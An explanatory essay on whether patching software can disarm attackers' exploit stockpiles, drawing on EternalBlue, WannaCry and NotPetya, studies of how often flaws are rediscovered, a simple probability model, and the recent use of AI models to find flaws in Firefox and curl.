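# Can Securing Critical Systems Make an Adversary's Attack Tools Useless? Software Hardening and the Limits of Perfect Security

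## What would it mean for an attack tool to become useless?

Software hardening means changing a computer system to make it harder to break into, for example by fixing mistakes in programs, switching off features that few people need and putting barriers around the rest. It is usually done to protect a particular organisation, but it may also have a strategic use. Intelligence agencies, armed forces and criminal groups build tools for breaking into other people's computers, and most of these tools work only because the target's software contains mistakes. Removing those mistakes should therefore make the tools useless and waste the money and years spent building them. How far this is true depends first on what "useless" means, because a tool that fails on one computer can still do serious damage to another.

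### From flaw to damage

An intrusion usually begins with a flaw, or vulnerability, which is a mistake in a program or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. For example, a file-sharing service might mishandle a malformed message and run commands hidden in it.

To use the flaw, the attacker needs an exploit, which is code, or sometimes just a procedure, that turns the flaw into access or control. One exploit may give access only to an ordinary user's account, so the attacker needs another to gain an administrator's powers. A sequence of exploits like this is called an exploit chain. Once inside, the attacker runs the payload, the program that does the spying or destruction.

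Hall (2017), in *Time Sensitivity in Cyberweapon Reusability*, a thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes a framework that adds one more part before these, the propagation method, which is how the weapon reaches its target (by email attachment or USB stick, for example). The parts are separable, so an attacker can put a new payload behind an old exploit or deliver a payload with no exploit at all. Hall lists ways to get in that need no secret flaw, such as emails that trick staff into opening malicious links, guessed passwords and insiders who plug in a device.

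The most valuable exploits target a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so even careful users have no fix to install. (The term can also refer to the exploit itself.) Once the maker learns of the flaw, it can write a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw. Exploits that depend on the flaw then fail on any system with the patch installed.

Hall sets out the steps needed to reach that point when the first warning is an attack. The victim has to notice the attack. Somebody has to work out which flaw the attacker used, perhaps from very few traces, and the maker has to write a patch and test that it breaks nothing else. Then the patch has to reach every user, and every user has to install it. Until that last step is complete, the attacker can use the same exploit again, on the same victim or on others. The patch gap is the final part of this delay,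 from when a fix is published to when users install it.

An attacker can also lose an exploit before using it. A security test may reveal the flaw it relies on, or a routine update may remove that flaw by accident. A stockpile, the set of unpublished exploits an attacker holds for later use, is therefore an unusual kind of arsenal. Max Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time* that cyberweapons differ from other weapons in kind as well as in degree, because their ability to cause harm is temporary.

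### EternalBlue, before and after the patch

The best-known example of an attack tool losing its effectiveness is EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows built by the US National Security Agency (NSA). It used a flaw in an old version of Server Message Block (SMB), the protocol Windows computers use to share files over a network. Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017) explains that an attacker could run code on a vulnerable machine by sending it specially crafted messages. Nobody at the target had to open an attachment or type a password.

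The NSA kept the Windows flaw that EternalBlue exploited to itself for more than five years. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) relays a Washington Post report that the people who worked with the tool marvelled at its power and worried about the damage it could do if it got out. Some officials discussed telling Microsoft about the flaw, but the agency did so only after learning that somebody might have stolen the tool.

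Microsoft released the patch on 14 March 2017. On 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue and other NSA tools online, and Microsoft's engineers reviewed the leaked exploits the same day. Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) lists twelve exploits. Nine relied on flaws that Microsoft had already fixed, and the other three did not work on any version of Windows or of its Exchange mail server that the company still supported. The March patch had fixed the flaws used by four of the nine. Microsoft had fixed those used by the other five years earlier, in one case before it released Windows Vista. Either the NSA had kept some obsolete tools, or it still had targets that ran very old software.

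News reports repeated Microsoft's assurance that up-to-date customers were protected. Satter (2017) wrote in *Microsoft says users are protected from alleged NSA malware* that the company's statement had eased fears of havoc across the internet. The assurance was correct, but the havoc still came four weeks later.

On 12 May somebody released WannaCry, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that used EternalBlue to spread. It encrypted the files on the computers it reached and demanded a ransom in Bitcoin. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), which examined the attack's effects on England's National Health Service. The worm locked 34 of 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and related services, out of some of their devices. Another 46 trusts were disrupted without being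 infected, some because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. Five trusts diverted ambulances to other hospitals, and NHS England estimated that the NHS had cancelled about 19,000 appointments. The disruption might have been worse if a security researcher had not activated a "kill-switch" in the worm that evening.

All the infected NHS organisations ran Windows either without the patch or in a version too old to receive it. But most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and for which the patch had been available for eight weeks. The National Audit Office adds that better management of internet-facing firewalls would have protected even the organisations that had not patched. Switching off the old version of SMB would also have made EternalBlue fail. Microsoft released the patch to all users of Windows XP, Windows 8 and Windows Server 2003 only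 once the attack was under way, a step that Microsoft's *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017) described as "highly unusual".

NotPetya appeared on 27 June, when every administrator had already heard of EternalBlue, yet it could spread even to machines that had the March patch. Microsoft (2017) traced some of the first infections to the updater of M.E.Doc, a legitimate Ukrainian program for tax accounting. From the first infected machine in a firm, NotPetya spread across the network in two ways. It used EternalBlue and a second leaked NSA exploit, EternalRomance, both of which the patch stopped. It also stole passwords and open login sessions from the infected machine and used them, with ordinary Windows administration tools, to copy itself to other machines and run there. The patch did not prevent this second method. People often log in with administrator rights on several machines,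 so one set of stolen credentials could give access to much of a network.

Gofman (2017), a security researcher at Microsoft, listed the exploits as an optional step for when the other methods failed. He also wrote that the steps ran simultaneously, so their order is somewhat unclear. Either way, NotPetya's developers had built in a replacement for EternalBlue before they released the malware. The British and American governments later attributed the attack to Russia, and the White House called it "the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history" (Fortune, 2018).

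### Four senses of "useless"

The events of 2017 fit several claims about an attack tool, and it is easy to start with a modest claim and end up asserting a much bolder one.

In the narrowest sense, an attack tool becomes useless when one exploit stops working. EternalBlue stopped working on 14 March 2017 against any computer patched that day, but two months later it still worked on thousands of NHS computers. Strictly speaking, an exploit is useless only against a particular machine in a particular state.

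A bigger claim is that an entire stockpile fails against one target. The April leak comes close to a real case. None of the twelve exploits that Microsoft examined would have worked against an organisation that ran only supported, fully updated versions of Windows. But the Shadow Brokers could publish only what they had, and outsiders do not know what else the NSA held. The timing was also fortunate, since the flaws used by four of the twelve were still unpatched six weeks earlier.

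A stronger claim is that the adversary cannot replace what it has lost. The EternalBlue case offers little evidence either way. The patch fixed one flaw the NSA had been using, but the agency kept its staff, its budget and its experience of finding such flaws, and Windows is a very large program in which to look for more. Losing a tool sets a state back, but the setback lasts only if new flaws have become too rare or too expensive to find.

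The strongest claim is that the adversary cannot get the effect it wants by any route. An attacker usually runs an exploit to achieve something else, such as reading a minister's email or stopping a port from working. The NotPetya attackers achieved this kind of goal even on machines where the exploit no longer worked.

These claims involve two different goals for the defender. Perfect security means that no attacker can succeed by any route. Practical security means that attacks cost too much, fail too often or do too little harm to be worth making, so it depends on economics as much as on engineering.

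### The argument in four premises

The idea that defenders could disarm attackers by fixing software has gained support now that AI models can find many flaws. In April 2026 the team behind the Firefox browser announced fixes for 271 flaws that it had found with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and wrote that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier quoted the announcement and agreed with it, assuming that defenders can write the patches and get them to users quickly.

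Speedy delivery is only part of what the argument requires. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. Attack tools depend on flaws in software.
2. Defenders can find and fix the flaws that the adversary has or would find.
3. The fixes reach the machines that matter.
4. The adversary has no cheap substitute for the tools it loses.

How much of this must be true depends on which sense of "useless" the defender has in mind. All four senses assume that the tools rely on flaws, but they differ in what else they require.

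| Sense of "useless" | Flaws that defenders must fix | Machines that the fixes must reach | Cheap substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exploit stops working | The one it uses | The machine under attack | Make no difference |
| A stockpile fails against one target | Every flaw in the stockpile that the target's software contains | All of the target's machines that an attacker could reach | Make no difference |
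| The adversary cannot replace what it lost | Those, and the ones it would find next | Those of every target the adversary cares about | Make no difference, as long as the claim concerns exploits only |
| The adversary cannot get the effect by any route | The same | The same | Must not exist |

Each row of the table adds to the defender's work and changes the kind of work involved. A hospital's technicians can keep its computers patched, but they rely on Microsoft and outside researchers to find unknown flaws in Windows. The last row goes beyond repairing software to include stolen passwords, dishonest employees and suppliers such as the makers of M.E.Doc.

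The events of 2017 exposed weaknesses throughout the argument. WannaCry did its damage because an existing fix had not reached the machines that mattered. NotPetya had an easy substitute for the exploit. The premise about finding and fixing flaws held, since the patch came out before the leak, but for a reason that defenders cannot count on. Microsoft closed the flaw after a warning from the agency that had been using it, which gave the warning because it had lost control of the tool. An adversary whose stockpile is still secret has no such reason to warn anyone. Against that adversary, defenders have to search without knowing which flaws it holds, and they have to fix enough of the others that it cannot find new ones.

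## How many flaws must be fixed before an attacker runs out?

The answer depends on how many flaws there are to find. In 2014 Schneier asked whether flaws in software are sparse or dense. If they are sparse, each fix closes a noticeable share of the ways in, and enough fixes will leave an attacker with none. If they are dense, one more fix changes nothing and the effort of finding the flaw was wasted. Geer (2014), in *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet*, a post to a security mailing list, wrote that removing one flaw from six is an improvement of about 15%, while removing one from six thousand "has no detectable value".

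Geer believed that flaws were scarce enough for a government to buy them all and publish them. He added that his view might change as machines wrote more of the world's code, though he could not tell in which direction.

### Sparse in one program, dense in the world

Robert Graham gave a different answer in 2016 on the blog Errata Security. He argued that flaws are sparse in any one program, so researchers who concentrate on an important one, such as the Chrome browser or the encryption library OpenSSL, can find and remove enough of them to make it much safer. But the world contains an enormous amount of software, and developers add flaws faster than anyone removes them.

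On this view, the number of flaws that matters depends on what the attacker wants. A spy who must read the messages on one minister's iPhone needs a flaw in that phone's software. Graham noted that such flaws had become so hard to find that hackers could earn $1 million for one. A criminal who will take a ransom from any hospital can use a flaw in any program that any hospital runs.

The number of flaws also varies from program to program. In *software security, disclosure, and bug bounties*, a reply to Geer, Guido (2014) argued that a program's architecture determines how many it has. OpenSSH, a tool for logging in to remote computers, has few because its developers add little new code and work from a stable specification. Browsers' JavaScript engines have many because browser makers compete on speed and keep rewriting them, so new flaws probably replace the ones they fix. Guido proposed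 using bug bounties, the rewards that software makers pay for reports of flaws, to gauge how many remain. If a company can buy flaws in its own product for $500 each and still has more than ten to fix every month, the product is probably full of them. If the price rises and the supply falls, the company is making progress.

A more pessimistic argument comes from the theory of computing. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, concluded that any modern software in use always has more undiscovered flaws. The argument starts from Alan Turing's proof that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop (the halting problem). Spring imagines a procedure that labels every state a program can reach as secure or insecure. To work for any program, it would have to determine how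 many states there are, and therefore whether the program ever stops. Such a procedure cannot exist, so there is no general way to list all of a program's flaws.

Real computers have limited memory, unlike Turing's theoretical machine, but Spring shows that this limit hardly helps. A program that uses 3.5 gigabytes of a phone's memory has about 10 to the power of 8.4 billion possible states. Cryptographers treat 10 to the power of 77 possibilities as too many to search.

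The proof supports a weaker claim than Spring's conclusion. It shows that no general method can confirm that no flaws remain, but a program may be free of flaws even if nobody can confirm it. Spring also leaves open whether defenders could make the next flaw cost more to find than it is worth. If they could, an attacker might run out of flaws worth finding long before every flaw was fixed.

### A model of the stockpile

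Simple arithmetic shows how much turns on the number of flaws. Suppose that a program has N flaws, that the defender fixes m of them, and that the attacker holds exploits for k of them, each using a different flaw. Suppose also that the defender's fixes fall on the N flaws at random, since the defender does not know what the attacker holds. Each of the attacker's flaws then has a chance of m/N of being among those fixed. The chance that the fixes remove all of them is approximately

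(m/N)^k

The exact value is slightly lower, because one fix cannot remove two of the attacker's flaws. The table gives exact values.

| Flaws in the program (N) | Flaws fixed (m) | Exploits held (k) | Chance that every exploit fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 3 | 72% |
| 2,000 | 18 | 3 | less than one in a million |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 3 | 73% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 10 | 35% |
| 2,000 | 1,990 | 10 | 95% |

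The same 18 fixes would probably disarm the attacker in the small case but almost certainly not in the large one. Two thousand flaws is a realistic number for a big program. According to TechSpot (2026), the number of catalogued flaws fixed in each release of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, rose during 2026 from about 500 to nearly 2,000. Many of these would be of little use to an attacker, so the relevant N is smaller than the total, but nobody knows by how much.

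The size of the stockpile also matters, because k is an exponent. Fixing 90% of the flaws gives the defender good odds of disarming an attacker with three exploits, but poor odds against one with ten. For a 95% chance of disarming the attacker with ten, the defender has to fix about 99.5% of the flaws, leaving no more than ten out of 2,000.

This test is demanding because even one surviving exploit counts as a failure. A defender interested in practical security would also look at how many exploits survive. If the defender fixes 90% of the flaws, an attacker with ten exploits keeps one on average. An attacker with one exploit left can still break in, but has no spare if that exploit fails.

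The defender's odds also improve when the attacker needs a chain of exploits to break in. Suppose the defender has fixed only half of the flaws and the attacker holds nine exploits. If each exploit is enough to break in, the chance that all nine fail is about 0.2%. If they form three separate chains of three, the chance that every chain fails rises to 67%, because one fix is enough to break a chain. If the attacker can swap exploits between chains, that chance falls to 33%. Barriers that force an attacker to use several exploits can therefore help the defender as much as fixing many more flaws.

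The model describes a single moment, but the number of flaws changes as developers write new code and fix old flaws. In *To Burn or Not to Burn*, a 2017 column for the computing association USENIX, Geer and the cryptographer Jon Callas borrowed a formula for this from epidemiology. In a stable population, the number of people who have a disease equals the number of new cases a year multiplied by the average length of the illness in years. Similarly, a program that gains 100 flaws a year, each lasting seven years, contains about 700 at any time. Finding flaws twice as fast would cut this to 350, but the total can reach zero only if developers stop adding new ones.

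### When both sides find the same flaws

Real searches are not random, which can greatly help the defender. Some flaws are obvious to anyone who reads the right part of the code, while others appear only under rare conditions. If both sides find the easy flaws first, the defender will tend to fix the ones the attacker holds. Suppose the attacker can find only the 100 easiest of the 2,000 flaws. Fixing those 100 disarms the attacker, even though 95% of the flaws remain.

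Attackers can also try to reduce this overlap. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a 2026 essay on how AI changes the search for flaws, describes an attacker's arsenal as the flaws the attacker has found minus those that defenders have also found. Its example is fuzzing, which automatically feeds a program malformed input to see what makes it crash. Two people who fuzz the same code in the same way will find many of the same flaws, so attackers look in the parts of programs that defenders do not fuzz, some of which they can identify from public reports. The defender's fixes then remove fewer of the attacker's flaws than the same number of random fixes would.

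The overlap between the flaws attackers find and the flaws defenders find therefore matters most. Researchers usually study this overlap by measuring rediscovery, which is when two parties find the same flaw independently.

In principle, researchers could also use rediscovery to estimate the total number of flaws. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and counting how many marked fish appear in a second catch. If two teams each found 50 flaws and had five in common, this method would give a total of about 500. Spring explains why it fails for flaws found by fuzzing. It is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw, and the method assumes that the two samples are independent. If both teams prefer easy flaws, their finds will overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate will be too low.

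### Two measurements from 2017

Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a real stockpile in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the US research institute RAND Corporation. A private group they call BUSBY gave them information about more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. Ablon and Bogart worked out which of the underlying flaws had since become public and which remained secret.

Outsiders found and disclosed about 40% of the flaws over the 14 years. But a stockpile's owner would probably discard dead exploits regularly, so Ablon and Bogart split the 14 years into shorter periods and removed the dead exploits after each one. Outsiders found 5.76% of the flaws then in the stockpile in the median year, and 0.87% in the median 90-day period.

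Ablon and Bogart also used 127 of the exploits to estimate how long one lasts. The average was 6.9 years from BUSBY's discovery of the flaw to its public disclosure. A quarter of the exploits lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. Many of the flaws were still undisclosed when the study ended, so Ablon and Bogart calculated the average by assuming that the risk of disclosure stays constant over time.

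These two results do not fit together well. If the risk were constant, an average life of 6.9 years would mean losing about 13% of exploits each year, more than twice the reported 5.76%. The lifespan estimate left out exploits for abandoned software, which nobody will ever patch, and this may explain part of the gap. The yearly figures also varied widely, so the median may be a poor guide to the average. The low rediscovery rate became the report's best-known number, but the lifespan data suggest it understates how fast exploits in the stockpile were lost.

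Some people in the trade also thought that exploits died sooner. Brown, an exploit seller at Exodus, said in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* (2017) that the average life was closer to one year and the maximum was three. The exploits that BUSBY had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, closer to Brown's estimate. A review in BASIC's *Zero Days, Millions in damage* criticised the report for a poor data set and flawed assumptions.

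Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used public and company records instead. They collected 2,679 reports of flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted how many had come from at least two different parties. The rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. These figures are from the October 2017 version of the paper. An earlier version gave higher rates for the two browsers, partly because Google's own testing system had automatically filed some of the duplicates in the Chrome records.

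The gap between the studies is widest over short periods. Herr and colleagues found that other people had rediscovered 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws within three months, compared with less than 1% in Ablon and Bogart's RAND report. The main reason is that Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public found a flaw that one skilled private group already had, while Herr and colleagues measured how often any two parties reported the same flaw to its maker.

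The flaws also differed. BUSBY kept flaws it could turn into working exploits, whereas the other data set included only flaws that somebody had found and reported, which favours flaws that are easy to find. Researchers also watch each other's work, so one report about a component can lead others to examine it, and any flaw they then find is not a fully independent discovery.

Herr and colleagues probably missed some rediscoveries as well. People have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out, so few later rediscoveries are counted. Records can also omit a finder. OpenSSL's records credit only one for Heartbleed, a serious 2014 flaw, although two teams found it within days of each other.

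The RAND data are the closer match for a stockpile held by an intelligence agency, but neither rate is nearly high enough to disarm an attacker with many exploits. If rediscovery removes each exploit independently, with the 21.9% chance found for Android, the chance that an attacker loses all of ten exploits is about one in four million. With the 40% that BUSBY's flaws reached over 14 years, it is about one in ten thousand. The true chance is somewhat higher, because the discovery of one flaw often leads people to similar ones nearby, so an attacker can lose several exploits at once.

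Ablon and Bogart concluded that the small overlap could mean either that flaws are dense or that they are very hard to find. If flaws are dense, an attacker that has lost its tools can soon find others. If they are hard to find, a stockpile lasts a long time but is slow to rebuild.

### Have AI tools raised the overlap?

Both studies date from a time when people did most of the searching for flaws. Defenders and attackers can now use the same AI models on the same code, which should lead them to more of the same flaws. The clearest sign of this comes from Linux, whose creator, Linus Torvalds, complained in May 2026 that the project's private security list had become almost unmanageable because of "different people finding the same things with the same tools", as Slashdot (2026) reported. New guidance for the project states that several researchers using these tools regularly find the same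 flaw, "often on the same day". Torvalds also wrote that flaws found with AI are "pretty much by definition not secret", in a message quoted by Tom's Hardware (2026).

These complaints show that duplicates are common, but not how common, and they cover only flaws that people chose to report. Several experiments from 2026 give a better idea of how much overlap there is.

The same model can find different flaws each time it searches the same code. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) compared two runs of each of several models on the same code. Of the confirmed flaws found in either run, 35% to 83% were found in both, depending on the model. An attacker who searches more often than the defender can therefore find flaws the defender missed, even if both use the same model.

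Models seem to find well-known kinds of flaw most consistently. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a test of models on JavaScript code, each model scanned the same code five times. The models found 158 flaws that a conventional scanning tool had also flagged, and 85% of these appeared in all five scans. Only 14% of the models' other reports appeared in all five, and nearly half of them appeared in just one. Some of those other reports are probably false alarms, so the difference may exaggerate how unpredictable real discoveries are.

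Different models also find different flaws. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether ten models could find flaws that AI systems had already discovered in real software. There were 21 flaws that all ten found and 11 that none did. Most of the 21 were in programs written in JavaScript or PHP, which are common on websites, while nine of the 11 were in C, the language of most operating systems. Spreading a fixed number of scans across different models found more flaws than repeating the same model, because the flaws they miss only partly overlap.

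A gap in ability between the two sides can matter even more. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models the exact files containing six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the Firefox fixes. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Newer models would probably do better, but at any given time, whoever has the strongest model or spends the most on searching can know of flaws that others cannot yet find.

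AI has probably raised the overlap most for flaws that any widely available model can find, which makes those flaws poor choices for a stockpile. The size of this effect on the flaws that intelligence agencies keep is unknown. Measuring it would require comparing a recent private stockpile with public disclosures, as Ablon and Bogart did for the years before 2016, but these experiments compare one model's findings with another's or with already known flaws.

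If AI lets defenders find most of the flaws in a program, however, the overlap matters less, because even random fixes would hit most of a stockpile. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* guesses that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools, found 70% to 80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. If defenders fixed all of those, the model above gives a 34% to 51% chance of disarming an attacker with three exploits, and a 3% to 11% chance against one with ten. These odds are much better than the 2017 figures imply, though an attacker with ten exploits would still usually keep at least one. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* also predicts that later models will find fewer hidden flaws in the same code. Schneier predicted in September 2026 that the number of flaws found would keep rising and then fall as AI systems ran out of flaws to find.

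### How use wears out a tool

A stockpile also shrinks when its owner uses it, because every intrusion gives the victim a chance to record the exploit and send it to the software's maker. If each use carried a 5% risk of exposure, an exploit would have a 36% chance of surviving 20 uses. Attackers therefore have a reason to save their best exploits for important targets and use less valuable methods on everyone else. Even when hardening does not stop an attack, it can raise the risk of exposure through better monitoring.

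Unused exploits expire too, in line with Smeets's point about cyberweapons, and routine updates threaten them far more often in some products than in others. RAND researchers found that minor updates arrived every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems. They estimated that a cyberweapons programme would need $125 million to $375 million over five years to keep at least five weapons in working order. For exactly five weapons, that is $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year. That cost would deter most criminal groups but not a major state.

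A defender who captures an adversary's tools can speed up the process by "burning" them, or exposing them so that software makers can fix the flaws they exploit. Geer and Callas picture each attacker's tools as a circle that partly overlaps with everyone else's. Burning a tool takes it away from everyone who holds it, so burning does the most good when many attackers share the tool. But the adversary also learns that it has lost control of the tool, and a defender who uses the same tool for spying loses it too.

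A secret tool also adds less danger than its owner may suppose. If other attackers already have most of an adversary's tools, the adversary adds to the threat only through the few that no one else has. If AI leads many attackers to the same flaws, each fix takes a tool away from more of them at once.

An attacker that loses a tool this way may be able to replace it quickly. Ablon and Bogart report that BUSBY took a median of 22 days to turn a usable flaw it had found into a working exploit, though people in the trade told them that finding the flaw usually takes longer.

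## Are the flaws in heavily checked software running out?

An attacker that loses its tools can replace them as long as there are new flaws to find. Some of the best evidence on whether flaws can run out comes from Firefox, Mozilla's web browser, and curl, a tool and code library for transferring data that runs inside billions of devices. Experts had examined both programs for decades before AI models started searching them. Both teams publish the flaws they fix, so outsiders can track how many are found and how serious they are.

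### Mozilla's claim that "the defects are finite"

In April 2026 Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced the 271 Firefox fixes and argued that "the defects are finite" and that defenders would soon be able to find them all. Browser makers, Mozilla wrote, had long privately thought it unrealistic to eliminate exploits. They tried instead to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with almost unlimited budgets could buy them, and so easily lost that even those attackers would use them sparingly. They had settled for practical security, but Mozilla now thought that something close to perfect security was possible.

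The argument starts with fuzzing, which covers some parts of a browser well and others badly. The best human researchers find what it misses by reading the source code and reasoning about it, but few people can do this and the work is slow. An attacker needs only one flaw and can devote months of an expert's time to finding it, whereas a defender would need the same effort across the whole program. The gap between what machines can find and what people can find therefore favours the attacker.

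According to Mozilla, Claude Mythos Preview closed that gap. The Firefox team judged it as capable as the best human researchers and knew of no type of flaw that people could find and the model could not. The team also had not seen the model find anything that an elite researcher could not have found. Mozilla reasoned that because Firefox was designed in modules for people to understand, its flaws should be understandable to people too.

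A program has a finite number of flaws because it has a finite amount of code. The claim depends on whether all of them can be found, and Mozilla's evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The team could examine only flaws that a person or a program had already found. Its record would therefore omit any flaw too subtle for both the researchers and the model, as well as any ordinary flaw that both happened to overlook. A model that can find every type of flaw can still miss many examples of each.

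Mozilla qualified its optimistic forecast in a footnote. If AI writes more of a program, the code may become too complicated for people to understand, and the difficulty of finding its flaws may grow at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. Mozilla therefore called it essential to keep critical software understandable to people. The forecast applies to code like today's Firefox and could fail for a browser that AI had largely rewritten.

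Two weeks after the announcement, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* was more cautious, reporting that the engineers had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden flaws. They were also scanning mainly files and functions selected by human judgement and automated signals, so some parts of the browser had received much less attention than others.

### The Firefox record

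Mozilla's engineers gave an AI model one part of the code at a time, told it that the part contained a bug, and had it write and run tests until it could trigger one. This filtered out most of the plausible but false reports that had made earlier AI audits impractical. They then ran many such searches at once, removed duplicates and passed the results to developers. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

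The numbers that came out of this and later work do not all count the same thing.

| Period or release | What the number counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A typical month in 2025 | All security fixes | 20–30 |
| Firefox 148, early 2026 | Fixes for flaws found with Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 |
| February and March 2026 | All security fixes, per month | 60–70 |
| Firefox 150, April 2026 | Fixes for flaws found with Claude Mythos Preview | 271 |
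| April 2026, all releases | All security fixes | 423 |
| Firefox 159, 27 October 2026 | All catalogued flaws fixed in that release | 167 |
| OpenAI's announcement, 5 November 2026 | New high-severity flaws found with GPT-6 Cyber | 81 |

Besides the 271, April's total included 41 flaws reported by outsiders and another 111 that Mozilla found itself. About a third of those 111 also came from Mythos Preview but were fixed in other releases. Another third came from other models, and the rest from older methods such as fuzzing. One of the flaws, in the code for a common element of web forms, was 15 years old, and another was 20 years old.

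News reports have mixed up the two autumn figures. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026), a Brazilian report, credited OpenAI's tools with finding all 167 flaws fixed in Firefox 159, but 167 is the total for the release. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) breaks that total down by severity into 108 high, 52 moderate and seven low.

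OpenAI's figure of 81 covers flaws found by one model, GPT-6 Cyber, which the company released to approved security teams in November. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that Mozilla rated these flaws high severity. Even if Mozilla fixed all 81 in Firefox 159, at least 27 of that release's high-severity flaws must have been found by other means. The 81 may also be spread over several releases, because Mozilla (2026) credited an OpenAI researcher with flaws fixed in Firefox 154, in August.

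### Is Firefox's supply falling?

Mozilla's graph of monthly fixes ends at April's 423, and two later changes make it hard to extend. The first is in how Mozilla counts flaws. Software makers list flaws in a public catalogue under Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) numbers. Mozilla used just three of these numbers to cover 316 internally found bugs in Firefox 150. By October it was giving each memory-safety flaw its own entry instead of grouping them, as it explained in *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026). Anyone who compared the catalogue entries for April and October would therefore see a sharp rise that came largely from the new way of counting. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, partly because software makers need not assign numbers to flaws they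 find themselves.

The other change is that Firefox now has a new release every two weeks, as OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 159* (2026) notes, so each release covers less time. April's 423 fixes work out at about 200 every two weeks. Firefox 159 came out two weeks after its predecessor and fixed 167 flaws. On this rough comparison, Mozilla was still fixing flaws at more than 80% of April's pace half a year later, and several times faster than in 2025.

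The flaws had not become noticeably milder either. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws from April (66%) as high severity, and the share in Firefox 159 was 65%. If searchers had been running out of flaws to find, the serious ones would probably have become scarce first.

One release is a small sample, and OpenAI's new model may have caused a temporary burst of discoveries. Some of the flaws may also have entered the code after April. But it is unlikely that all 81 did, so the spring searches probably missed serious flaws that a newer model could find. This is consistent with the claim that the defects are finite, but it casts some doubt on the idea that a model as good as the best researchers can find them all.

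### Curl as a natural experiment

Curl is in some ways a better test than Firefox, because it is much smaller and its developers publish verdicts on the reports they receive. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, also writes about the reports as they arrive. Curl has had five official outside audits, the latest by the security company AISLE. According to Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), few other projects have had as much scrutiny in recent years.

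In May 2026 Stenberg reported that Mythos had found a flaw in curl. The fixes in the 24 June release included at least three for new problems involving a trailing dot in a hostname. One of these problems could make curl accept a cookie for every site under an ending such as co.uk. Stenberg had written about trailing dots before, and on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, he predicted a third episode. The team then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July to recover from the workload.

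On 24 August Stenberg wrote that only three flaws were waiting for the next release. Mythos could find no more, and OpenAI's scanner, Codex Security, showed an empty list. AISLE then ran its AI system on curl. It had sent 29 reports by the next day, and within days the curl team had accepted six as low-severity flaws. This account comes from *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). Fort is an interested party who reported the flaws and whose company sells such scans. But Stenberg had published the empty results before AISLE's came in, and the curl team decided which reports were valid.

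The release of 14 October fixed 22 more flaws. AISLE found 18 of them, bringing its audit's total to 24. One of the other four was among the worst in years. A researcher at Anthropic found it with the company's new OSS Scanner, a service that checks important open-source programs, and reported it on 15 September, three weeks after Anthropic's Mythos had found nothing.

In late October the curl team signed up for OSS Scanner, and on 5 November it received 45 reports in a single email. One claimed a medium-severity flaw and the other 44 claimed low-severity flaws. According to Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team judged five to be real security flaws, all of low severity, and 36 to be ordinary bugs with no effect on security. Three were not bugs. The last report was completely wrong, and the change it proposed would have created the flaw it warned about.

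Even so, confirmed flaws were still turning up. In his weekly email of 14 November, Stenberg counted 18 waiting for the December release, a month after a release that had fixed 22.

### What an empty scan means

An empty scan means that one tool, set up in one way and run for a certain time, found nothing more. How much this says about the program depends on how likely the tool was to notice a flaw that was there. If a program has n flaws left and a scan has a chance p of finding each one, independently of the others, the chance that it finds none is

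(1 − p)^n

AISLE's 24 flaws give a rough value for n in August, assuming they were all in the code by then. A scanner with a 10% chance of finding each flaw would have found none of them about 8% of the time. For a scanner to be more likely than not to find none, its chance of finding each flaw would have to be below about 3%. So the other scanners were probably very poor at finding these particular flaws, even though Mythos had done so well on Firefox.

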